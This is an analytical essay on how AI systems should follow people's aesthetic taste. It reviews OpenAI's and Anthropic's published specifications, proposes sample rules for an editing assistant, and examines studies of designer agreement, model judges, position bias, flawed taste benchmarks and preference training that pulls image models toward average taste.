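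The remaining standard is to "offer three designs that differ in kind, and let the person choose." It suits the bakery owner, who will recognise a good logo more easily than she can describe one. It fails if all three logos are the same wheat sheaf in different browns, or if the person has to choose among three options for every caption in a parish newsletter. The system also needs one of the other standards to decide which designs to offer, because the owner can't pick a logo she never sees.

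On a real job these standards conflict. Suppose a retired bus driver sends forty pages about her working life and writes, "Tidy this up but keep it mine." Most readers, on average, would prefer a dramatic opening and short paragraphs. Her request rules most of that out, but leaves unclear whether her constant "and then" is untidy. Her old letters are full of "and then", which suggests it is part of her voice. An experienced editor would move her account of a strike from page thirty to page one.

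A sensible assistant would correct the spelling, keep "and then", leave the pages in order, and suggest in a note that the strike might make a better opening. If she is interested, it could show her two versions of the first page. Her request determines what the assistant may change, and her letters help to interpret it. The expert's view is useful as advice. The average matters least here, though it would matter more if she wanted to sell the book. A specification therefore needs to rank the standards, because none of them is enough alone.

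### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026, is a public document describing how the company wants its GPT models to behave. The revision contains little about style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, which included sections on a warm, empathetic manner and on suitable formatting, along with the principle that people should be able to create "without arbitrary restrictions".

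The new version gives more guidance on how a model should learn what someone prefers. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that instructions don't cover every situation, so models also need to understand human intentions and values. A German article, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), sets out the resulting rules on memory and context, which cover the funeral card example. The model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

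OpenAI also ranks its rules by how easily people can override them. The *Model Spec* (2025), the previous year's version, distinguishes user-level defaults, which change only on explicit instruction, from guidelines, which context alone can change. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the new one keeps this distinction. Most rules of taste should be guidelines, so that someone who orders a funeral card doesn't have to ask for one without balloons.

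One firmer default, according to Newsroom America, is that the model should approach questions objectively. It can take a particular perspective if a user explicitly asks, but not because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. A writer who asks whether a chapter works should therefore get an honest answer, even if she is clearly hoping for praise.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a user reflect before sending an angry email, but may not treat its forecast of the user's later opinion as a decision the user has made. This rule works well for taste. An assistant can warn a shop owner that customers won't be able to read the script lettering on a van, but it can't quietly replace the lettering just because it predicts the owner will come to hate it.

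OpenAI explains separately why its models should follow instructions that some people would disagree with. It argues that if models obeyed only the instructions that fit the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. A company that enforced its own view of beauty would be in a similar position, with less at stake.

A model still has a style after its developer deletes the written rules on style. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that on the day of the revision OpenAI also made GPT-6's chat responses more concise and less flattering for free users and Go subscribers. That may well be an improvement, but someone at OpenAI had to decide how concise the responses should be, and many users will never change the default. Outsiders can criticise a default more easily when the developer has written it down.

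Mowshowitz also objects to the deletions, because they included sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Anthropic asks its Claude models to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to respect people's right to make decisions within their purview. It counts creative work among the goods to weigh when a request might also do harm. It also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, a concern that goes beyond pleasing each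 user. Anthropic puts its detailed rules of taste, such as the ones against purple gradients, in the instructions for particular products.

### Does taste need rules of its own?

Both developers treat taste mostly as part of being helpful. There are four reasons to think this isn't enough and two to think it is.

Harm rules set a minimum that applies to everyone, and taste seems to have no such minimum. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has firm limits only where people need protection and leaves most other rules as defaults that users and developers can change. A firm limit on ugliness would be hard to define, since somebody will always want something ugly, such as an ugly Christmas jumper. An illegible exit sign is a problem because people may get hurt, which makes it a matter of harm rather than taste. The argument is sound,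 but it only separates taste from harm avoidance. Helpfulness also has few fixed minimums. For example, no rule sets the length of every answer.

Disagreement about taste also means something different from disagreement about harm. If three raters call a recipe safe and two say it would poison someone, somebody has made a mistake. The forty people who preferred the quiet poster may not have made one, so their votes are useful information about preferences. Some disagreements about harm do come from differing values, such as whether a joke is cruel, and people who rate posters sometimes click carelessly. But a developer usually has to settle on one rule about poisonous recipes, while different users can get different posters. This is a good reason to record who preferred what and to state in the specification whose preference counts.

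Variety can fall even when every user is satisfied. Suppose a thousand couples ask one system for a wedding invitation, and ten designs would please every couple equally. The couples will be just as happy if the system always picks the same design as if it picks at random, but in the first case they will all have the same invitation instead of ten designs among them. A developer who measures only average satisfaction won't notice the difference.

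This is the best of the four arguments, because no rule applied to one conversation at a time can detect the loss. Car exhaust is similar, since one car does little damage. A specification can require the system to vary its choices when several are about equally good, which leaves the couples no worse off. But it can't show the system what other customers received, so the developer has to monitor that. And when one design clearly suits a couple best, variety would mean giving them a worse one, which few couples would accept for the sake of culture at large.

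A system's choices can also change the taste it is supposed to serve. Arielli observes that musicians already compose tracks to match the preferences of streaming platforms. If listeners grow used to those tracks and rate them highly, a developer who retrains on the ratings is partly measuring the platform's influence. Arielli also cites commentators who see cafés, hotels and interiors converging on one look, although café owners copied each other before algorithms were involved.

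The mechanism is plausible, but influencing people's taste isn't objectionable in itself. Schools and radio stations do it too, and people are often glad afterwards that their taste changed, as Nguyen was when he stopped enjoying frozen dinners. The mechanism supports a more modest conclusion, that a system should give past choices less weight as they age and sometimes offer a person something outside them.

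For private work, however, a separate set of rules about taste would probably add little, because following a person's taste already looks like part of helpfulness. An editor who ignores a writer's taste isn't helping her, and OpenAI's rules on intent and memory cover most of what the writer would need. This argument is less convincing for a housing facade, since a system can help the developer who orders it and still ignore the residents. Harm rules won't help the residents much either, because a dreary facade doesn't injure anyone.

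The other reply is that much of what people call good design is ordinary craft. Crooked margins and unreadable captions are defects by almost any standard, and a system can find them without a theory of beauty. This is true of much everyday work, which is a good reason to list craft rules separately, where someone can check them. But someone designing a punk flyer breaks these rules on purpose, so even they should usually be defaults.

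On balance, a specification for helpfulness can cover taste without separate rules if it adds guidance on whose taste to follow, how long a preference lasts, what to do when a request leaves the style open, and when to consider people outside the conversation. The developer also needs to monitor variety across users.

### How closely to match

A specification that names whose taste to match can still require too close a match. Most discussion of aligning AI with human values concerns moral values, but Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, shows that the problem as researchers usually frame it also includes aesthetic ones. She uses examples from computer vision to argue that AI may be misaligned with human values in art. She still concludes that people should not want full alignment on aesthetic value, and she takes this to support Peterson's "moderate value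 alignment thesis", that alignment should be less than complete.

Arielli's examples show why complete alignment might disappoint. A music system aligned with average preferences would write simple songs with verses and choruses, and a novel-writing system would produce formulaic plots. He thinks interesting art often comes from violating average expectations. He also sees a danger in music so complex that people used to ordinary harmony can't bear to listen to it. One of his suggestions is a setting that adjusts the complexity to the listener, much as a chess program can play below its full strength.

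One objection to Helliwell's conclusion is that "full alignment" is ambiguous. People like to be surprised, and many want their taste to grow. A system fully aligned with those wishes would sometimes give them things they don't yet like, so the problem may be matching current preferences too closely rather than alignment itself. Another objection is that departing from human taste isn't valuable in itself. Most ways of breaking the rules of harmony sound bad, so a system that breaks them needs some idea of what a listener might come to enjoy.

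The case for moderation also depends on the job. The wedding photographer wants her colours matched exactly, so a system that surprised her would be broken, but a listener who asks for something new wants to be surprised. Since the same person may want either, it is best to let users set the amount of surprise, with a low default for editing and a higher one for recommendation.

Nguyen describes a different danger, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and gradually starts making decisions by it. A person who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring mostly about steps. A photographer might start using a program that shows an aesthetic score beside each picture. At first she happily disagrees with the scores, but a year later she deletes a blurred picture of her father laughing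 because it scored low.

Value capture happens to people, so it differs from what happened to FLUX.2-dev, the image generator whose pictures got worse while its preference score kept rising. The two problems can reinforce each other. If the photographer's choices start to follow the score, they will seem to confirm it, and a developer who trains on them will learn little about what she originally cared about.

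Simple measures can also be useful. A beginner may learn composition faster with a crude target than with none, and someone sorting nine thousand holiday pictures may be grateful for a score. Nguyen's comparison with games suggests that a score is fairly harmless if people can drop it as easily as players drop the goal of winning when a game ends. That is a reason for an assistant to hide scores until someone asks for them, and to say whose ratings they predict. It should prefer remarks that prompt the person to look at the picture again, such as "the lamp draws attention away from her face".

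### A sample specification

The following rules are for an assistant that edits text and lays out pages for the general public. The assistant gives priority to the current request, then to what the person has said about their lasting preferences, then to what it can infer from their earlier work. It bases its defaults and advice on expert standards. It uses average preference only to break ties, and only when the audience is broad and can't be consulted. The details, such as asking one question at a time, are reasonable guesses that a developer should test.

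Defaults:

1. Correct mistakes in spelling, alignment and legibility unless they look deliberate. If you can't tell, leave them alone and mention them.
2. When editing, make the smallest change that does the job. Keep the writer's vocabulary, rhythm and jokes.
3. When the request leaves the style open, take your cue from the occasion, the audience and the material. If several styles would work equally well, don't start with the same one every time.

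Explicit requests:

4. Follow a request about style even if most people, or most experts, would choose differently. If someone asks for an ugly jumper, make it properly ugly.
5. Apply a request to the present job only, unless the person says that it is a lasting preference. What they ask for today outranks anything they chose before.
6. If a request defeats the person's own purpose, say so once and then do as they ask. Refuse only if the result could put someone in danger, as an illegible exit sign could.

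When to ask:

7. Ask first if the answer would change the whole piece and a mistake would be hard to undo, for example because the piece is going to a printer. Ask one concrete question. "Do the guests already know the band?" is better than "What style would you like?"
8. If a mistake would be cheap to fix, make a draft and state your main assumption in a sentence.
9. If the person doesn't know what they want, show three versions that differ in kind, and say that the order means nothing. Don't offer a menu for small details.
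10. If other people will have to live with the result for years, ask whether anyone has consulted them.

When to volunteer an opinion:

11. If the person asks what you think, answer honestly and point to something that they can see or hear for themselves. Don't guess which answer they are hoping for.
12. If they haven't asked, mention errors of craft, a poor fit with the audience, and anything that they will be unable to undo. Keep other preferences to yourself.
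13. Don't give a score unless the person asks for one. If you give one, say whose ratings it predicts.

Hard cases:

14. A poet asks you to "fix" a poem that has no capitals and only one comma. Leave the capitals alone and ask about the comma.
15. A client who has always chosen pastels asks for "something different". A slightly darker pastel doesn't count. Show at least one design that her record gives you no reason to expect her to like, and tell her that you have done so.
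16. A widower asks you to improve a eulogy that is clumsy and plainly his own. Correct the date that he got wrong, mark the one sentence that listeners may misunderstand, and leave the rest as it is. If he asks whether it is good enough to read aloud, tell him which line is the strongest and why.

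## Testing a model's judgment against people's

A specification can name whose taste a system should follow, but it takes a test to find out whether the system does. Most tests mark answers against a key, but with taste the only key is what people chose, and people choose differently. Suppose a small publisher lets a system pick between cover drafts, and the system agrees with the art director on 60 pairs out of 100. A second art director might agree with the first no more often, so the publisher has to know how often people agree with each other before it can interpret the system's score. It also has to make sure that a system can't score well through a trick unrelated to the covers.

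### How far designers agree

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among ten professional designers, split into two panels of five. The designers compared posters, logos, invitations and similar work by four image models: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. One panel judged looks, based on overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy (whether the eye goes to the right thing first), colour harmony and typography. The other panel also gave an overall preference, and judged whether each design had the colours, layout and text that the brief asked for. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 briefs. For every brief, a designer had to choose between the four designs two at a time, without knowing which model had made which, and the six choices were used to rank the designs.

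Their main measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If one designer ranks four posters A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

Within the panels, average tau ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for correct text. The share of pairs on which two people agree is (tau + 1) / 2, so two designers agreed on about 55% of pairs for colour harmony and 61% for correct text, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was only 0.12 for whether the type looked good. It makes sense that people agree more about whether text is correct than about whether it looks good, although different designers judged the two.

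For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew small groups of people and items at random from older collections of ratings. Tau was 0.14 for sushi, 0.22 for popular films and 0.30 for AI pictures in a photographic style. Professional designers agree about posters roughly as much as the public agrees about sushi. This may be partly because all four image models are good. The designers would surely agree more if one of the four posters were clearly bad.

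Another measure is the majority share, the proportion of the panel on the winning side of a pair. It averaged 74%, which sounds like solid agreement. But one side of a five-person vote always has at least three votes, so five people tossing coins would average 69%. (Zhu and colleagues list 62.5% as the random figure in one table, but the probabilities in their appendix work out at 68.75%. The 62.5% is the chance of a 3–2 split.)

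Zhu and colleagues also counted preference cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle on 21% of briefs, while the panels produced one on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. The researchers conclude that designers share a weak common taste, blurred by individual differences, and that the data rule out opposed factions.

The evidence for a weak common taste is good, but the cycles can't rule out factions, because a cycle needs at least three competing orders. Suppose three designers rank the posters from loudest to quietest and the other two rank them from quietest to loudest. The majority picks the louder poster every time, so no cycle appears even though the designers are split into two factions.

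Tau rules out that split, because it would average −0.2. But four designers against one would average +0.2, which is within the range Zhu and colleagues found. In each panel, one designer was also repeatedly in the pair that disagreed most, and in one panel this was true for all five criteria. That designer may have unusual taste or may represent a fifth of the profession, and we can't tell which from a panel of five. If one designer in ten belongs to some school of taste, a random panel of five will include none of them 59% of the time. Factions matter because using a single pooled score would mean going against the smaller one every time, as with the forty people who preferred the quiet poster.

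In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had a larger panel of twenty designers each compare the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile screens. On average, two designers agreed on 62% of pairs, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. They agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as login pages and media players (54% to 57%).

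Peng and colleagues then asked the designers to explain their choices on the most evenly split pairs, and thirteen did. Many of them cared about the same things but wanted different amounts. Some liked a short, calm list, while others wanted every option on one screen. Some trusted a light page, while others thought a dark one looked more expensive. These sound like lasting tastes rather than mistakes, although GPT-5 sorted the explanations into themes and may have made them tidier. The researchers suggest that it may take more than 20 designers to find clusters of taste, such as a preference for minimalism. They also saw designers change their minds while deciding, so some of the disagreement comes from designers being unsure.

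### What a designer would score

The panel's votes show what score a person would get on the same test. In the data that Zhu and colleagues collected, designers voted 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. They calculate that a designer picked at random matches the panel 74.1% of the time, and they treat this as the ceiling for a model that imitates people:

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 = 0.741$$

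The paper describes the result as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but the formula counts the designer's own vote. When the five designers split 3–2 on a pair, the formula counts three of them as matching the majority, even though removing any one of those three would leave the other four tied. A model has no vote on the panel, so it doesn't get this advantage.

A fairer calculation compares each designer with the other four and counts a tie as half. On a 5–0 pair, everyone matches the others. On a 4–1 pair, four designers match and one doesn't, which gives 0.8 as before. On a 3–2 pair, the three in the majority each face a tie and earn half a point, while the two in the minority face three votes to one against them and earn nothing. That is 1.5 points among five people, or 0.3 each:

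$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 = 0.602$$

| Vote | Share of pairs | Share if everyone tossed a coin | Designer's score, own vote included | Designer's score against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average for these designers | | | 0.741 | 0.602 |
| Average for coin-tossers | | | 0.688 | 0.500 |

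The last row gives a simple way to choose between the formulas. Someone who votes by tossing a coin uses no knowledge of design and should score 0.5, but the original formula gives them 0.69.

A designer scores about 0.60 on this test, so a model that scores 0.60 is close to human level rather than 14 points below it. A model could also score higher. If it has learned the average taste, it has fewer quirks to skew its predictions, so it may predict a group's judgments better than most members of the group can.

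In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) compared beauty ratings of 347 photographs by 511 people with ratings by three AI models. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were considered frontier models in June 2025. Their ratings were closer to the human average than individual people's ratings were. They were also closer to a given person's ratings than another person's were, although the human average was closer still.

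The models' ratings also ran 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than people's on a nine-point scale. This does no harm if the models only rank photographs, but a rule such as "publish anything above 6" would accept some photographs that people rate below 6.

Abe and colleagues also asked about bodily sensations. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for photographs they found more beautiful. The models' answers showed no such link, and mostly tied beauty to weaker sensations in the hands and feet. A language model has no body, so its answers can only be predictions of what people would report. A model can therefore match people's beauty ratings without matching the sensations they report.

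### Nine ready-made judges and one trained on designers

A model judge is an AI model that scores or compares works in place of human raters. Zhu and colleagues tested nine ready-made ones on 4,320 pairs of designs each. Three were dedicated scorers, including a version of the LAION predictor. The other six were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each of these was given the brief and both designs, and picked the better one.

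All nine scorers got between 0.499 and 0.543 against the panel's majority, where 0.5 is chance. HPSv2.1, which was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated pictures, scored highest. The LAION predictor scored lowest. It doesn't take the brief as input, and it scored below chance, at 0.411, on whether a design had the right text.

The researchers then attached a small network to an existing model, which they left unchanged, and trained the network on the designers' votes. This network processed both designs together and scored 0.611. An earlier version scored each design separately and then compared the scores, as the Bradley-Terry method does, and reached only 0.583. Processing the designs together may help because some reasons for a choice are comparative, such as one poster having legible text when the other doesn't.

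Zhu and colleagues place this network 13 points below the human ceiling of 0.741. It scores slightly above the corrected human figure of 0.602, but it was scored against the majority vote of five designers, while each designer was scored against only four colleagues. Removing one vote at random to make the comparison equal turns some of the 3–2 pairs into ties and lowers the network's score to about 0.58, about two points below a designer's. Even that score may be too high, because the researchers picked the best of several versions using the same held-out pairs.

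The network also has a serious weakness that its average doesn't show. When all five designers agreed, it was right only 65% of the time. It did nearly as well on close calls, at 60%, where designers are poor guides to each other's votes, so its average still came close to a designer's. Some unanimous votes are luck, since five designers choosing at random would all agree 6% of the time, and a sixth designer wouldn't match every one. But a publisher would mind these mistakes more than a wrong guess about two equally good covers.

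The figures from Peng and colleagues need less correction. In their data, two designers made the same choice 62.4% of the time, which is the score to expect from a colleague. GPT-5, given no examples, correctly predicted individual designers' choices 57.7% of the time. A small model trained on 360 choices by one designer correctly predicted that designer's choices on new screens 60.2% of the time. The same model trained on choices by all 20 designers, with 20 times as much data, was right 57.5% of the time. The differences are small, but they suggest that a little data from one person can predict that person's taste better than a lot of data from other people.

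### Swapping the order

Model judges often favour an item because of its position. Testers detect this position bias by showing each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A judge that picks the same poster both times has a preference between the posters. When a judge instead picked whichever poster came first, showing only a preference for position, Zhu and colleagues gave it half a point for that pair, as if it had guessed.

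The effect was large. Depending on the model, the answer followed the position on 44% to 87% of pairs. The smallest version of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from China, followed position on 78% of pairs and matched the designers on 63% of the others. The largest followed position on 46% and matched the designers on 57% of the others. With half a point for every pair that followed position, both versions end up with about the same total:

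$$0.775 \times 0.5 + 0.225 \times 0.630 = 0.53$$

$$0.463 \times 0.5 + 0.537 \times 0.567 = 0.54$$

Zhu and colleagues see a trade-off here between bias and perception. A simpler explanation may be that a small model answers consistently only when the difference within a pair is obvious, and most judges would get those pairs right.

Other researchers have found the same bias in other tasks. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model chose among images for 300 prompts. Its choice changed with the order of the images on 54% of the prompts, and replacing the labels A, B and C with arbitrary codes didn't help. Keeping only the choices that stayed the same in every order more than doubled the model's advantage over picking at random, but left more than half the prompts without an answer.

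The bias depends on the material as well as the judge. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a general-purpose reward model, reversed its verdict on 30% of pairs in one collection of videos and 10% in another. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a test of speech judges, one model consistently favoured the first clip and another the second, so a correction for one judge could make another worse.

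Shuffling the order of each pair once keeps position bias from favoring one designer or system over another, but the judge's choice still depends on the order for many pairs. To find out how many, you have to show each pair in both orders.

### Stronger judges

The open-weight judges in these tests are much weaker than the strongest current models, so their near-chance scores may be a poor guide to how well the models available to publishers today would do. More recent results are better. For example, *AUV-Bench* (2026) reports moderate agreement between designers and leading models about how good interfaces look.

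*PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's judgment with people's on pixel art, the blocky style of early video games. Twelve AI systems each made a picture for the same 100 tasks, and ten people with art backgrounds ranked all twelve pictures for every task. The model judge scored each picture separately, using a written guide and a reference image. The researchers had used earlier pictures to settle how the judge worked, so these were new to it.

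They then held out one rater at a time and compared that person's rankings with the average of the other nine, so that no rater's own vote counted towards the average. The ten raters scored between 0.465 and 0.649 on a version of Kendall's tau, and the judge scored 0.554, ahead of three raters and behind seven. On this task, the judge matched the group's taste about as well as one of its less typical members did. Eight of the raters had also seen a reference for the task, which may have drawn their rankings towards the judge's.

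These tau values aren't comparable to the much lower 0.10 to 0.22 for graphic design. The average judgment of nine people is steadier than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. The twelve systems also differed greatly in ability, and five of them couldn't see the pictures they were drawing.

The judge did far better at ranking the twelve systems than at ranking individual pictures. Its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.958 with the human ranking, because mistakes about single pictures largely cancel out over 100 tasks. A publisher could reasonably use such a judge to choose between two design tools without trusting it to choose between two covers.

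The choice of judge can also decide the result. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) used four model judges to compare human-written and model-written critiques of photographs. GPT-4o preferred the model's critique in 89% of 600 pairs, and Claude Opus 5 in 51%. The two agreed on only 52% of pairs, barely more than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 agreed on 86%, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that either is right, since two judges can share a bias. All four ranked the leading models above the small ones, so here again the broad ranking was more dependable than individual verdicts.

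### When the test is at fault

A model may score well because the test is flawed. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) audited their own test, TasteBench, and published its flaws. The test has 250 pairs of items drawn from visual work (such as posters and photographs), branding, books, and technical material (such as diagrams). Three experts chose the better item in each pair.

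The better item came first in 239 of the 250 pairs, so a rule that always picks the first item scores 0.956. A rule that looks only for telltale words in the file names scores 0.912. Both faults are easy to make, because someone who collects good and bad examples will naturally put the good one on the left and call it something like "good_poster". They are also easy to fix. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the sides in a subset of 107 pairs, the share with the better item first fell from 92% to just under 50%.

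They also shuffled the pairs before testing any models, so position can't explain the scores of 0.972 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 0.960 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.956 for Claude Sonnet 5. But most of the test was too easy. The experts had been unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, and all five models got every book, branding and technical pair right. Wu and colleagues rightly treat those three subjects as unmeasured rather than solved. Only the visual pairs separated the models, with scores from 0.84 to 0.91, but there were just 80 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

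Models score much higher on TasteBench than they do against the designers' votes on posters, mainly because the tests differ in difficulty and partly because they tested different models. The scores alone could therefore mislead someone about how much taste models have. A publisher who wants a model to weed out hopeless covers can learn something from testing it on easy pairs, but one who wants help choosing between the last two drafts needs to test it on pairs that are just as close.

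Neither set of scores is much help in judging whether an attractive picture suits its occasion. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge this, using 301 cases, nearly all yes-or-no questions. In one example, a model approves a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its elegant cut. Claude Opus 5 answered 92% of the cases correctly. Four models built specifically to judge or criticise images all scored below 30%, including ArtiMuse, one of the scorers the ERNIE team tried.

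Always answering "no" would be right on 62% of the yes-or-no cases, and the specialist models did much worse than that. They answered "yes" in between 59% and 77% of the cases, when the right answer was "yes" in only 38%. The researchers had deliberately kept cases in which a picture's attractiveness alone doesn't determine the answer. The specialists would probably do better on ordinary requests, where an attractive picture is usually suitable too.

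Hu and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on the detail that mattered. In 36 cases, they altered that detail so that the right answer changed from no to yes. GPT-5.2 changed its answer correctly in 13 cases and in the wrong direction in 2. ArtiMuse changed its answer correctly in 6 cases and never in the wrong direction. In a separate check of 100 cases, people read the models' explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83 answers right, 79 of them for the right reason. ArtiMuse got 21 right, 3 of them for the right reason.

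Another way to get a dependable answer key is to damage good work on purpose. An, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, took professional designs and moved elements, swapped fonts, changed colours or blurred pictures. Human annotators then checked whether each change had caused a flaw, since a slightly bigger heading may do no harm. GPT-5, the best model they tested, was right 73% of the time about whether a design had a given kind of flaw.

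GPT-5 was much worse at pointing to the flaw. Its average score was 0.20 on a scale that measures how much the model's box overlaps the true one, from 0 for a complete miss to 1 for a perfect fit. Such a model might tell a designer that a page has an alignment problem but point to the wrong paragraph. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Even the 73% should be compared with a baseline. The researchers trained one model only on flawed designs, and it scored 21%, presumably because it reported flaws nearly everywhere. If so, the right answer was "no flaw" about four times in five, and a rule that always gave that answer would beat GPT-5. An and colleagues also left out creativity as too subjective. Their method suits craft quality, because moving a caption can clearly make a page worse, but such changes can't be used to test originality.

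### A small in-house test

The publisher can run a useful test in a week or two. The steps below test a model that compares cover drafts, but they work for most choices between two items. The numbers of pairs and people are rough suggestions.

1. Decide whose judgment counts. If the covers have to attract readers of crime novels, ask readers of crime novels. The art director's opinion answers a different question.

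2. Collect about 200 pairs from real work, with both drafts in a pair made for the same book. Include many close calls, because those are the choices that take up people's time. Add 20 pairs in which one cover is a deliberately damaged copy of the other, with a blurred picture or an unreadable title.

3. Ask at least five people to choose separately. Comparing two items takes less effort than giving each a score, as *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) points out. Participants in that study compared 600 pairs of screens in two and a half to four hours, so 200 pairs should take about an hour. Let people answer "no preference", and count those answers.

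4. Hide who or what made each draft, as the researchers behind *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) did for the designers in their evaluation. Shuffle the sides, and replace the file names with random numbers.

5. Show everyone 20 of the pairs again a week later, with the sides reversed. If people often contradict themselves, the pairs are close or the question is vague. If they stick to their choices and still disagree with each other, they have different tastes, and one pooled answer won't suit them all.

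6. Work out the human score by comparing each person with the majority of the others, counting ties as half. Check the formula on coin tosses, which should come out at 0.5.

7. Run the model on every pair in both orders. Give half a point when its answer follows the position, and report how often that happened. Score the model against the same groups of people that you used for the human score, leaving out one person at a time.

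8. Try some foolish rules on the same pairs, such as always picking the first cover, the brighter one or the one with the larger title. If a foolish rule does as well as the model, the test can't show that the model has any judgment.

9. Change the brief for a few pairs and keep the covers. A cover that suits a comic novel shouldn't still win when the book becomes a memoir of grief.

10. Report clear pairs and close pairs separately. A model that misses damaged covers isn't ready, whatever its average.

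11. State the margin of error. With 200 pairs and a score near 60%, it is about 7 points either way, so a lead of 3 points over another model means little. That margin covers only the choice of pairs. To allow for the choice of people as well, recalculate the score many times with random draws of both, and see how much it moves.

12. Keep 50 pairs aside while you adjust the model's instructions, and use them only for the final score. Record exactly which model ran. In the TasteBench trial, a service stalled and the researchers had to substitute a different model for one on their list, which they disclosed. Repeat the test when the developer releases a new version.

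13. Before you see the results, write down what you will do with them. If the model catches the damaged covers but does no better than chance on the close pairs, let it remove the worst drafts and have a person choose among the rest.

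## Testing for a pull towards average taste, and serving more than one

A model can match most people's judgments of most pictures and still fail someone who wants what most people dislike. For example, a theatre staging a play about a breakdown might ask an image generator for a murky poster with a blurred face and clashing colours. If the poster is crisp, well lit and attractive, the generator has followed average taste instead of the request. Tests on ordinary requests rarely reveal this failure, because someone who asks for a dog on a beach usually wants the picture to look nice.

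### Asking for ugly pictures

*Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a request conflicts with average taste. A language model rewrote 300 captions of everyday photographs, keeping the subject of each but asking for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. Ten image models then generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

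Several of the ten models were versions of the same model with different training. The starkest result came from DanceFlux, a version of the open-weight model Flux Dev that its developers trained further on a preference score. In about 64% of cases, the picture it generated from the rewritten caption fitted that caption no better than its ordinary picture did.

The table shows how much the scores of each model's pictures dropped on HPSv3, a preference scorer that gives most pictures a score between 0 and 15. A large drop is a good sign here because the captions asked for pictures that most people would rate poorly.

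| Image model | Further training | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for DanceFlux | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | A general preference score | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | One company's own taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next model | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | A general preference score | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | Not public | 9.4 |

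Preference training doesn't always do the same damage. The version tuned on PickScore produced prettier pictures than the model it started from, without measurably reducing the share of requests it met. Flux Krea's developers trained it towards their own taste, partly to avoid the usual AI look, and it handled the unusual captions better than Flux Dev, though this may be because it started from a rawer version of the model. Nano Banana also followed such requests well, so the pull towards pleasing pictures is avoidable.

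Guo and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test with faces. They wrote 30 neutral scenes, asked for a happy, angry, fearful or sad person in each, and scored the faces with BLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry, 0.33 for fearful and 0.36 for sad ones. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for all four. BLIP may recognise some emotions more easily than others, but that can't explain why DanceFlux scored higher than Flux Dev on happy faces and lower on the other three.

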